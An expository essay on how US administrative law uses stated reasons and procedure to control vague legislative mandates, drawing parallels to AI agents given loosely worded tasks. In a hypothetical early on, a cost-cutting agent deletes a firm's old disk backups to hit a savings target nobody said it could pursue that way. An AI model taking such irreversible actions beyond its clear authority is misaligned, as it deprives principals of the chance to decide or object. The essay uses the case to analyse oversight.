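# Stated reasons and procedure as substitutes for precise mandates, in administrative law and for AI agents

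## Vague mandates and two ways to control them

Administrative law governs how government agencies use the powers a legislature gives them. Much of it exists because legislatures tend to state those powers loosely. The US Congress, for example, has told agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates and to license broadcasters as the "public interest" requires (Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, an annotation of the US Constitution). US law lets the agencies decide which rates and broadcasters qualify, but an agency must usually publish its proposal, hear objections, state its reasons, and defend them in court if sued. People have long asked how far such duties can replace a clear instruction from the legislature. The same question now applies to software, because companies sell AI systems that carry out loosely worded tasks with little supervision.

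### The legal terms

A legislature delegates when it gives someone else the power to act on its behalf. Discretion is the freedom to choose among the options that power allows. A mandate is broad when it leaves the important choices to whoever carries it out, and gap-filling means making one of those choices. Broad mandates date back to at least 1789, when a one-sentence statute granted pensions to wounded Revolutionary War veterans under whatever regulations the President might direct (Mechanick, 2026, *The first two eras of administrative procedure*).

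The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the general US statute on agency procedure. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an agency as any authority of the federal government, with exceptions that include Congress and the courts. It defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Nearly every other final agency decision, such as whether a particular applicant gets a licence, is an "order", or individual decision. The Act sets procedures for both rulemaking and adjudication (the making of orders), according to *Administrative Procedure Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure.

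Two provisions matter most here. Section 553, also in the National Archives text, covers rules. The agency must publish a notice that identifies its legal authority and the substance or subject of the proposal, let interested people send in data, views or arguments, and attach to the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice and comment. It has large exceptions, among them military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits, contracts and general statements of policy, and an agency may skip it for good cause if it gives its reasons for doing so. Section 706 covers court review, in which judges examine whether the agency acted lawfully. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011), a court must set aside action that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", beyond the agency's statutory power,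 or in breach of required procedure. The arbitrary-and-capricious test asks whether the agency reasoned its way to its choice, and an agency can pass it without having made the best choice. (Its most demanding form goes back to a 1983 case known as *State Farm*.)

### Why mandates have gaps

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, asked 137 congressional staffers who draft statutes, from both parties and both chambers, why statutes contain ambiguities. Of these staffers, 99% named the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time, and 91% a wish to leave the decision to an agency. These percentages are too close to make ranking the reasons useful. Staffers could also name several reasons, so the figures show how familiar each reason is, not how many ambiguities it explains.

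More time would close some statutory gaps, and more expert staff would close others. Gaps left for the sake of consensus are harder to close, because members who disagree on a point can all vote for a bill that does not settle it. If they had to settle it, the bill might fail. Drafters also leave some gaps to agencies on purpose. One staffer told Gluck and Bressman that regulators have the expertise and that things work out better when the agency handles them.

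The Supreme Court has said that Congress "simply cannot do its job" without the power to delegate in broad terms (quoted by Justia). *The Once and Future Legislature* (Bull, 2025) disputes that Congress is incapable of writing detailed instructions, based on the statutory delegations behind two years of major regulations. Its publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, is an advocacy group. The survey partly supports each side. Complexity and lack of time are the constraints the Court had in mind, but Congress could choose to make the decisions it would rather pass on.

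Private people who get others to act for them leave gaps in their instructions for much the same reasons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) approaches AI through the common law of agency, the judge-made law on lawyers, brokers and others who act on someone's behalf. (In administrative law an "agency" is a government body, but here "agency" means the relationship between an agent and a principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for.) A principal often cannot foresee every contingency, or expects the agent, who is better trained, to judge better when the time comes. Instructions that tried to cover everything would be cumbersome and costly, and would reduce the benefit of delegating.

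Kolt defines an AI agent as an AI system that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. In his example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter, which customers it may target or how it may market to them. Kolt uses concepts from agency law to analyze the problem, but he does not claim that such software is an agent in the legal sense. The standard restatement of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

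Suppose a firm rents servers and storage from a cloud provider for $50,000 a month, and a manager tells an AI agent to cut the bill by a fifth, or $10,000, "without hurting the service". The agent moves servers that sit mostly idle to smaller sizes, which saves $6,000, and deletes old copies of the firm's disks, which saves the remaining $4,000. Nobody told it whether the old copies count as part of the service. Customers never use them, which suggests that they don't, but an engineer who expects to restore a disk from one after a failure would say that they do. If the agent had kept the copies, it would have cut the bill by only 12%, and the instruction doesn't specify whether missing the target is better or worse than taking a risk with the copies.

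This gap could have any of the usual causes. The manager may not have thought of disk copies, or may not know what engineers keep them for. Writing a page of conditions may have seemed too much work for one month's saving. Or the finance office and the engineers may disagree about how many copies the firm should keep, and the manager's phrase let both approve the task. The phrase also has a weakness that computer scientists know well. Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, warns that an AI system will often push to an extreme whatever its user cares about but left out of the objective, and here only the bill, not the service, has a number attached.

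### Writing a more precise mandate

The direct remedy for a vague mandate is to make it more specific. The manager could have added that the agent must keep every disk copy less than a year old, which would have prevented the question for those copies. Legislatures can do the same. Huber and Shipan (2012) write in *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking* that specific statutes make it harder for officials to adopt policies the legislative majority would not want, while vague ones give officials a larger part in making policy. Their book, *Deliberate Discretion?*, predicts that legislators have a stronger incentive to write detailed statutes the further officials' goals diverge from those of politicians.

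Some evidence suggests that legislators behave this way. *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts* used software that parses grammar to measure how much detail US state laws contain, and found more detail after reforms that gave agencies greater independence. This fits a theory that legislatures write more detailed laws when they can no longer steer an agency by other means, though measuring detail cannot show whether the agency then complied. A staffer in the congressional survey likewise said that when an agency's past behaviour shows it won't do what drafters want, they write it explicitly into the law.

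*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines who has to do the work of making a command precise. In the paper, a "rule" is a command whose content its author fixes in advance, and a "standard" is one that gets its content only after people have acted. (The term "rule" has a different meaning in the APA, and a rule in that sense can be very vague.) Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret for the people who must decide how to act. A rule therefore seems worth the effort where the same question keeps coming up. Writing a policy on disk copies would probably be worthwhile for a firm that runs a cost-cutting agent every month, but it might not be for a firm that runs one once.

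A more precise mandate also closes only the gaps its author noticed. If the mandate protects the disk copies, the agent might look for its last $4,000 in old activity logs or in the spare machines engineers use to test changes, which the manager may not have considered either.

### Leaving the mandate vague and governing the choice

The other method leaves the mandate vague and regulates whoever fills in the gaps. The political scientist McCubbins combined both methods in one model, in which Congress sets an agency's discretion by choosing what it may regulate and what procedures it must follow when it decides. On this view, procedure itself limits the agency's power, and Congress can tighten it while leaving the scope of regulation wide.

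US constitutional law now relies partly on that combination. The Supreme Court has required little more of Congress than an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency. According to Justia, a grant of power is constitutional when the statute's standards are combined with notice, a hearing and a statement of findings, so that a court can review what the agency did.

Congressional drafters also connect the two. In the survey by Gluck and Bressman, 88% said that authority to make rules by notice and comment is always or often relevant to whether they intend an agency to fill gaps. The staffers may think that public comment makes it safer to leave a gap, or they may simply see rulemaking power as the tool agencies use to fill one. One of them said that an agency without that authority has less flexibility to interpret, which suggests the second explanation.

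Agencies explained their actions long before a general statute required them to. Mechanick describes a mid-nineteenth-century federal steamboat safety board that stated the basis and purpose of each new rule in a preamble and set aside time at its annual meeting to hear petitioners. Congress had been asking agencies for reports on their work, which pushed them to become more formal and keep more careful records. Agencies thus began giving reasons partly to answer to Congress, which had delegated power to them, and the duty to answer to the public came later.

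Private law has a more limited version of the same control. Kolt writes that an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, pass on facts the principal would want to have, and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty, which bars it from exploiting a gap for its own benefit. He suggests a similar duty for AI agents, and training that leaves them uncertain about the principal's goals and so more inclined to ask. But each question uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. One question about disk copies would have taken the manager a minute, while asking about each server might have taken the afternoon.

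Under notice and comment, an agency fills in what Congress left vague, normally before anyone has to comply, and outsiders can object in the meantime. An AI agent that records its reason while deleting a disk copy interprets its instructions and acts on that interpretation in one step. To give anyone the same chance to object, the firm would have to make the agent announce the deletion and wait.

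### What a duty to give reasons might achieve

Requiring reasons might produce better choices. Someone who expects to explain a decision may look harder at the facts, and someone who must hear objections will learn from them. Mechanick reports that the committee President Roosevelt had his Attorney General set up before the APA thought that, for some rules, the people an agency regulates should be able to present facts and arguments to inform or persuade the agency before it decided.

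A written reason helps a reviewer detect bad choices, because the reviewer can test it against the evidence the decision-maker had. The same committee wanted courts to "check extremes of arbitrariness or incompetence" but did not expect them to guarantee correct decisions, because correctness is a matter of judgment. Such review should catch a choice that nobody could reasonably defend, but it will let through a mediocre choice with an adequate defence.

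The most ambitious hope for stated reasons is that they give a decision legitimacy, meaning that the people it affects have good reason to accept it as rightfully made even if they disagree with it. On this point, stated reasons are hard to compare with a precise mandate. Justia gives two purposes for requiring a statute to contain standards: to give courts a measure for judging what officials do, and to keep fundamental policy decisions with the body directly responsible to the people. Stated reasons can plausibly serve the first purpose, because a court can hold an agency to its own explanation. They do not obviously serve the second, because the official explaining the policy is still unelected.

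Evidence for one of these effects may not support the others. If an experiment finds that people weigh information more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, that supports the claim about better choices. If a court catches an agency in a false explanation, detection worked in that case. Neither result gives the people who lost out a reason to accept the outcome. Even a survey in which they say they accept it would not quite settle whether they should, since a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a decision that does not deserve it.

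The cloud bill example shows that the three do not always occur together. Suppose the agent had written, before deleting anything, that nobody had opened the old copies for a year. Writing this might have led it to check whether the firm had other backups. An engineer who read it in time could have objected that people open backups only after something breaks. But whether the firm should treat the deletion as a choice made rightfully on its behalf depends on whether the manager had given the agent authority to make that decision, and the written reason cannot supply that authority.

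## Court rulings on whether procedure can rescue a vague mandate

US courts have considered whether procedure can make up for a vague statute mainly in cases about the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand over its legislative power. The Supreme Court's "intelligible principle" test comes from a 1928 case about tariffs. By Justia's count, the Court has found only two unconstitutional delegations to public officials. Both were in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and the Court ruled on both in 1935. Judges discussed procedure in those two cases and in several later ones that the government won. It is often hard to tell how much the procedure mattered, because the judges also relied on the wording of the statute.

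### Orders without findings

One section of the Recovery Act let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which was oil produced above state quotas. Violators faced a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison. President Roosevelt imposed the ban in July 1933 with a one-sentence order that cited the Act but gave no reasons. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether Congress had declared a policy on such shipments, set a standard for the President, or required him to make any findings before acting. Chief Justice Hughes found that Congress had done none of these, which was enough for the Court to strike down the section.

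Hughes also objected that the order contained no finding and no statement of the President's grounds. Even if the Act's opening list of aims could be read to set conditions for a ban, he wrote, the President would still have had to meet those conditions and show that he had met them, since otherwise they would not restrain him at all. Hughes also tied the point to due process. If an official's authority to create a crime depends on certain facts, the government must show, before it punishes anyone, that the official determined those facts.

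Under this objection, an order without findings can fail even if the statute is adequate, but it does not follow that good findings would have saved an order under an inadequate statute. Hughes quoted the Court's earlier statement that a legislature must give an agency both "a certain course of procedure and certain rules of decision". Justice Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the Act's aims gave the President enough guidance and that nothing obliged him to state his reasons.

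The litigation also showed how casual federal procedure was at the time. Some of the oil producers had challenged a clause in a related industrial code, and a trial judge had forbidden officials to enforce it. But an executive order had removed the clause before the suit began, and none of the producers, prosecutors or lower courts had known.

### The poultry code and the Federal Trade Commission

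The other 1935 case, *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, concerned a much larger power. The Recovery Act let trade associations propose "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and these became law when the President approved them. The Schechter company was convicted of violating the code for live poultry in and around New York. Its offenses included letting customers pick individual chickens from a coop.

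"Fair competition" is no vaguer than some phrases the U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted. The closest was "unfair methods of competition", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had power to stop and which the Court conceded nobody could define precisely. Hughes explained the Court's different treatment of the two phrases partly by procedure. Congress had designed the FTC to resemble a court. The FTC had to issue a formal complaint, give notice, hold a hearing, and make findings of fact supported by evidence, and judges could then review whether it had stayed within its authority. "Unfair methods of competition" could therefore get its meaning case by case. The Recovery Act dispensed with all of these procedures.

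That passage is the best support in the 1935 cases for the view that procedure can compensate for vague words. But Hughes immediately added that the two schemes also differed in subject matter. The FTC condemned particular practices, while the codes could regulate wages, hours and anything else that might help an industry recover. He treated railways and radio in the same way. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to hold hearings and make findings, but it also worked within railway law that Congress itself had written. Since the approved schemes had both narrower subjects and better procedure, we cannot tell from the case whether either would have been enough alone.

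The poultry code shows more about what kind of procedure fails to help, because its approval did involve some procedure. Roosevelt stated in his order that interested parties had received notice and that officials had held hearings. The Administrator for Industrial Recovery reported that the code's sponsors represented about 90% of the industry and that the code should raise employment by 19.2%. The Secretary of Agriculture mostly copied the Act's aims into his report and declared that the code would serve them.

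None of this persuaded the Court. The Act required the President to find that a code would "tend to effectuate" its policy, and Hughes said this was really an opinion about the general effect of a scheme of laws rather than a finding. The Act had so many aims that almost any code would meet the requirement. The reports did not limit the President either, because he could accept, change or ignore them. So a hearing adds little if its results bind nobody, and the same is true of a required finding if the statute gives the official nothing definite to find.

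### Price control and the "statement of considerations"

During the Second World War, the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 gave a Price Administrator power to set maximum prices that "in his judgment will be generally fair and equitable" and would serve the Act's purposes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), an appeal by defendants convicted of selling wholesale cuts of beef above the maximum price. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) write in their edited version of the *Yakus* opinions that the decision effectively ended nondelegation challenges.

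Congress had required the Administrator to publish a "statement of the considerations" behind each regulation. Chief Justice Stone wrote that the Act's standards, "with the aid of" this statement, were precise enough for Congress, the courts and the public to tell whether the Administrator had followed them. The statement could plausibly help with this, because a price in cents per pound does not show whether the Administrator considered prices in the base period, as Congress had told him to. A statement can show this, and a challenger can then dispute it.

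Stone did not say that the Act needed the statement to survive, and other parts of his opinion suggest that it did not. He compared "fair and equitable" prices with equally loose standards from earlier cases, such as "just and reasonable" rates, and concluded that the Administrator had no more freedom than the officials in those cases. He also distinguished *Schechter* on grounds unrelated to giving reasons: Congress had specified the method (maximum prices) and given the power to a public official instead of to private businesses.

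Justice Roberts, in dissent, counted seven purposes in the Act. One was to prevent "speculative, unwarranted, and abnormal" price increases, words on which people "may differ radically". Another was to secure adequate production, which could justify higher prices, while the other purposes mostly supported lower ones. Because the Administrator alone would balance these purposes, Roberts could hardly imagine a price that anyone could prove fell outside the Act. If he was right about the purposes, the statement of considerations would not have helped much. A court could have learned from it which purpose the Administrator preferred, but would have had to accept any of them.

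The rest of the procedure was fairly limited. According to *The Price Control Act*, a contemporary article on the statute's procedure, the Administrator could hold formal hearings before a regulation took effect if he thought them advisable. Sellers had 60 days to protest afterwards, first to the Administrator and then to a special appeals court. The *Yakus* defendants had not done so, and the majority held that they could no longer challenge the regulation at their criminal trial. Justices Rutledge and Murphy accepted the delegation but dissented on this point. In *Bowles v. Willingham*, a companion case about rents, the U.S. Supreme Court again connected the two issues, finding the Act's standards adequate for the court review that Congress had provided.

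### Davis's proposal and the wage freeze

By the 1960s the nondelegation doctrine hardly constrained anyone. In *A New Approach to Delegation* (1969), the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that it had failed both to stop delegation and to make Congress supply meaningful standards. He wanted courts to use it instead to protect people from unnecessary and uncontrolled discretion. Under his proposal, judges would shift their focus from the words of the statute to the protections that officials actually provided, including safeguards such as hearings, findings and review, and standards that the agency had written for itself. Courts would eventually require agencies to limit their own discretion through rules as far as practicable.

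The proposal is attractive to people who deal with agencies because a published agency rule that specifies who gets a licence protects an applicant better than a statute that mentions only the "public interest". But under Davis's test, Congress might do nothing and the delegation could still be valid because the agency had behaved well.

A court came close to this approach in 1971. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 had authorised the President to issue whatever orders he deemed appropriate "to stabilize prices, rents, wages and salaries", and in August 1971 President Nixon froze them all for 90 days. The meat cutters' union, whose members were due a rise of 25 cents an hour that September, argued that Congress had given him a blank check. In *Amalgamated Meat Cutters & Butcher Workmen v. Connally* (Leventhal, 1971), a three-judge federal court rejected the challenge.

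Most of Leventhal's reasons concerned what Congress had done. It had barred the President from freezing wages and prices below their May 1970 levels, limited his power to single out one industry, and let the Act run for only months at a time. A committee report had mentioned a three-month freeze, and earlier wartime controls showed what "stabilize" usually meant. Leventhal also read into the Act a duty to be broadly fair and avoid gross inequity.

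Leventhal then said that once the freeze ended, the executive would have to develop standards for any later controls and follow them. The President's discretion, however wide at first, would therefore narrow as he used it. Leventhal required an "intelligible administrative policy" that Congress, the courts and the public could hold the executive to, though he did not ask for formal findings. He was also scornful of the idea that access to a court was enough by itself. He thought that if judges had no standard to apply, court review would exist only in name and would strengthen executive power.

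Leventhal quoted Stone's sentence about the statement of considerations as authority and called the paragraph around it "crucial". That probably stretches *Yakus*. The 1942 Act expressly required a published statement, but the 1970 Act did not state a duty to develop standards, so Leventhal had to find that duty implicit in the Act and inherent in the rule of law. Nobody can say whether the 1970 Act would have survived without that duty, since it was one of about ten considerations. The losing side did not appeal, as Justia notes, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the case.

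The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the challenges to national regulations, took a similar view that year outside constitutional law. In *Env't Def. Fund, Inc. v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (1971), it urged courts to make officials spell out the standards behind their discretionary decisions in as much detail as possible.

### The ozone standard

The same court took the idea furthest in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA set a new ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, after also considering 0.09 and 0.07.

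The EPA knew of no safe level of ozone above zero, so it needed a reason to stop lowering the limit. Its argument for moving from 0.09 to 0.08, that fewer people would have trouble breathing, also supported moving to 0.07 and on down to zero. The EPA said it stopped at 0.08 because the health effects below that level were less certain, no member of its scientific advisory panel had backed a lower limit, and 0.07 was closer to the ozone levels that sometimes occur naturally. Two of the three judges found these reasons inadequate. Effects become less certain at each step down, so uncertainty could equally have justified stopping at 0.09. The panel members had expressed a preference without giving a principle for it, and any lower limit is closer to the natural level.

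The judges accepted the factors the EPA considered, such as how severe the effects were and how many people suffered them, but objected that it had never said how much of each was too much. They compared the agency to someone who is told to pick "big guys" and announces that he will go by height and weight, but names no cut-off. Weighing health against cost would have provided a cut-off, but the D.C. Circuit had long read the Act to forbid the EPA from considering cost when it set these limits.

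The court left the Act in place and sent the matter back so that the EPA could extract a definite standard from the statute. It suggested that the agency might develop a common measure of harm that combined the number of people affected with the severity and likelihood of the effects. The judges reasoned that an agency bound by its own standard is less likely to act arbitrarily, and that a court can review its decisions more easily. They admitted that the remedy did nothing to keep the important choices of social policy with Congress.

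Judge Tatel dissented. He thought the Act gave at least as much guidance as statutes the Supreme Court had upheld, and that the EPA had explained itself adequately.

### *Whitman*

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this part of the ruling. Justice Scalia reasoned that the constitutional question is whether the statute hands over legislative power. If it does, an agency that picks a limit for itself is using the power that Congress was not allowed to give it, because choosing the missing standard is the legislative act. An agency's restraint therefore cannot affect whether the statute is valid. In the ozone case, an EPA formula for acceptable harm might have been consistent, public and easy for judges to apply, but the EPA would still have chosen it instead of Congress.

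An earlier case, *Lichter v. United States* (1948), seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The Court upheld a power to recover "excessive profits" from war contractors and referred to how officials had interpreted that phrase. According to Justia, the Court said in *Whitman* that *Lichter* mentioned the officials' regulations only because Congress had later written them into the statute. On that reading, an agency's standard can become the legislature's only if the legislature adopts it.

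Scalia then held that the Clean Air Act gave enough guidance on its own, because "requisite" meant sufficient but not more than necessary. The Court said that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader power, and that these air standards called for substantial guidance because they affect the whole economy. But it had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much. The Court also agreed with the D.C. Circuit that the EPA could not consider cost.

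*Whitman* rules out Davis's proposal as a constitutional test, along with that part of Leventhal's reasoning which counted the executive's own future standards in favour of the Act. It does less damage to *Yakus*. Scalia's target was "voluntary self-denial", and the Price Administrator's statement was not voluntary. Congress had demanded it, so it was part of what Congress enacted. A defender of procedure can therefore argue that *Whitman* leaves room for duties that the statute imposes. (Kevin Stack and Lisa Bressman, both legal scholars, have built fuller theories that give procedure a constitutional role.)

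The argument has some support in *Opp Cotton Mills v. Administrator*, a 1941 case on minimum wages. The Court listed the statute's standards, the required procedure and the record of the agency's action together as what allows Congress, the courts and the public to check whether an agency has followed its mandate.

Suppose a statute told the EPA to set whatever air rules it thought best, after notice and comment and with a full statement of reasons. Congress would have imposed these duties, but the EPA would still be choosing the policy, and a judge reviewing its reasons would have no instruction from Congress to compare them with. It is hard to see how Scalia's argument could uphold that statute. *Schechter* supports this conclusion, since the Act there required a finding and that requirement did not save it. In *Yakus* and *Opp Cotton Mills*, the Court described checking an agency against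 standards that Congress had already set. So the defence seems right only in the weaker form that required procedure can make a loose statutory limit enforceable but cannot replace a missing one.

Procedure also matters when a statute's validity is not at issue. The ozone case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which in 2002 reviewed the same limit under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court applying this test considers only the grounds on which the agency relied. The court upheld the 0.08 limit, requiring the EPA to have reasoned its way to it but not to identify a precise level below which the risk became negligible. In 1999 the court had found the EPA's explanation too indefinite to supply a missing constitutional standard, but in 2002 it accepted that explanation as justification for a choice under a valid standard.

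### The most recent rulings

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payments, and the challengers objected that Congress had not capped them. Justice Kagan, writing for six Justices, found limits in the statute itself. It called for contributions "sufficient" to support the service, which she read to mean enough and no more, and it described the kinds of service that could qualify. She quoted *Opp Cotton Mills* on whether courts and the public can tell if an agency has followed the law, but she applied the idea to the statutory standards and did not rely on the FCC's duty to explain its decisions to fill a gap in them.

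Procedure mattered more to a different objection, the challengers' argument that the FCC had handed government power to the private company that estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter. Kagan answered that the company only advises. The FCC approves its budget and the payment rate, forbids it to make policy, and hears appeals from its decisions. Several of these controls come from the FCC's own rules. Those rules therefore counted towards validity by showing that the FCC had kept its power, though they did not define the power Congress had given it. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and would have held that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to tax.

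In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), as in *Panama Refining*, a President had restricted trade under a brief grant of power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after he declares a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from most countries. Six Justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so the Court did not rule on whether Congress could have delegated so much power. Justice Thomas did address delegation in his dissent, arguing that the limits on it do not apply to import duties.

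Procedure played a supporting role in the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the emergency statute with laws that plainly give Presidents power over tariffs. Those laws cap the rate or duration, or require an investigation first, and he took these limits as a sign that Congress had not meant to grant the same power without limits through a general word like "regulate". The missing procedure thus helped show what the statute meant, and the President's own explanations could not change that meaning. Trump's tariff orders set out their grounds at length, unlike Roosevelt's one-sentence ban on hot oil, but they failed because Congress had not given him the power they relied on.

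## Court rulings on what counts as an adequate reason

If an agency has the power it claims, a court then asks whether the agency has justified how it used that power. Judges developed their answers mostly in cases that the statute could not settle because it left the agency a choice, and they first had to decide whose reasons count.

### The *Chenery* rule

The standard for an adequate reason comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company that owned water, gas and electric utilities needed approval for a reorganisation from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. While the SEC considered successive plans, between November 1937 and June 1940, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares. Under the last plan, their preferred shares would have become more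 than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud and conceded that the managers had paid a fair price and hidden nothing. It still refused to let them convert these shares as other holders could, and approved the plan only on condition that they received their purchase price plus 4% interest instead.

The SEC said it was applying principles courts had already laid down for trustees. Justice Frankfurter found no such principle in the cases it cited. Courts did not forbid managers to trade in their own company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC made a better argument before the Supreme Court, which was that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that it had studied enough reorganisations to know a strict rule was wise. Frankfurter accepted that Congress had left the SEC free to adopt stricter standards than the courts had. But the SEC had not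 claimed to be doing so when it decided, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had acted on. The Court added that those grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

An appeals court normally upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter explained why courts treat agencies differently. An appeals court can reach a legal conclusion itself, but Congress has given the policy choice to the agency alone, so judges who supplied a missing policy reason would be making that choice. In his words, "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". Kevin Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts also regularly uphold federal statutes on grounds Congress never stated. An agency's stated reasons therefore matter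 legally in a way that a legislature's do not.

In a private letter about the draft opinion, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that the case would have been totally different if the SEC had put its experience into a general rule. He had only hinted at this in the opinion because he feared the SEC would take a plainer statement as an invitation to issue such a rule.

The SEC instead reconsidered the same case without hearing new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. This time, according to Bolinder's *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026), the SEC presented the order as an exercise of its own administrative powers. The appeals court set the order aside again, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947 in an opinion by Justice Murphy. The managers lost the same shares on the same evidence four years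 later. They had gained only that the SEC had to reconsider the policy and take responsibility for it, rather than attribute it to the courts as it had before.

### *Overton Park* and explanations written for a lawsuit

Unlike the SEC, the Secretary of Transportation in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (Marshall, 1971) had given no reasons for his decision. He had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a Memphis park, which would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres. Congress had forbidden such funding unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary never explained why other routes would not work or why engineers could not redesign the road. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted sworn statements, prepared for the lawsuit, that he had made the decision himself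 and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts accepted the statements.

Justice Marshall held that the law did not require formal findings for this kind of decision, but he rejected the sworn statements as post hoc rationalisations, meaning justifications given after a decision that may not be the real basis for it. The APA requires courts to review the "whole record", so he sent the case back for the trial court to examine the material that had been before the Secretary when he decided. If the record did not show which factors the Secretary had considered, the trial court could make the officials involved testify, or could require formal findings. The Supreme Court warned that such findings would be partly post hoc and that the trial court must view them critically.

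Marshall wanted the inquiry into the facts to be "searching and careful", but he kept the final test narrow. A judge asks whether the official considered the relevant factors and whether he made a clear error of judgment. The judge may not choose a different route just because it seems better.

How much such a review can achieve depends on the statute. The government argued that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh the park against the cost and disruption of other routes. Marshall answered that a route through parkland will nearly always be cheaper and less disruptive, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. He concluded that Congress must have meant to protect parks except in unusual cases. The trial court could therefore check the record for evidence that this case was unusual.

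### Seat belts, airbags and *State Farm*

The standard formulation of hard look review, the demanding form of the arbitrary-and-capricious test, comes from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983). A 1966 law required the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were "practicable" and met "the need for motor vehicle safety". The Secretary delegated the task to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Over about 60 rulemaking notices, officials imposed, amended, withdrew, reimposed and again withdrew one requirement of a rule called Standard 208.

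The standard, first issued in 1967, required carmakers to install seat belts. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. These were airbags and automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the occupant. For a time carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an interlock that kept the car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Most chose the interlock, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the department from requiring or allowing it. In 1976 the Secretary suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected similar resistance. His successor reimposed it in 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Manufacturers could choose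 which device to install, and NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in 40%.

By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. In February a new Secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and that October NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It still thought the technology worked. But people would have to reattach a detached belt themselves, just as they have to buckle an ordinary one, and NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points. It considered costs of about $1 billion unreasonable for such an uncertain benefit. It also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules in general. The insurance company State Farm and an association of insurers challenged the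 withdrawal.

### The four grounds

Justice White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He then gave four grounds on which a rule would normally be arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
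- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

The second heading clearly covers NHTSA's treatment of airbags, though White did not sort the agency's mistakes this way. NHTSA had added automatic belts to the standard because it believed they would protect people as well as airbags. If detachable belts did not, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still described as effective in its own 1981 analysis. Yet its explanation never discussed that option. In court, the defenders of the withdrawal offered reasons for not requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the likely public reaction. White refused to consider these reasons under *Chenery* because NHTSA had not given them. He added that agencies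 need not examine every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing standard already provided for them.

The third ground fits NHTSA's dismissal of "continuous" belts, which cannot be detached but let out slack so that the wearer can climb out. NHTSA grouped them with the interlock and worried that people would fear being trapped after a crash. But in 1978 it had approved such a belt from General Motors and said it expected no serious problems with escape. Continuous belts also do not stop the car from starting, as the interlock did, and NHTSA gave no reason to think drivers would resent them as they had resented the interlock.

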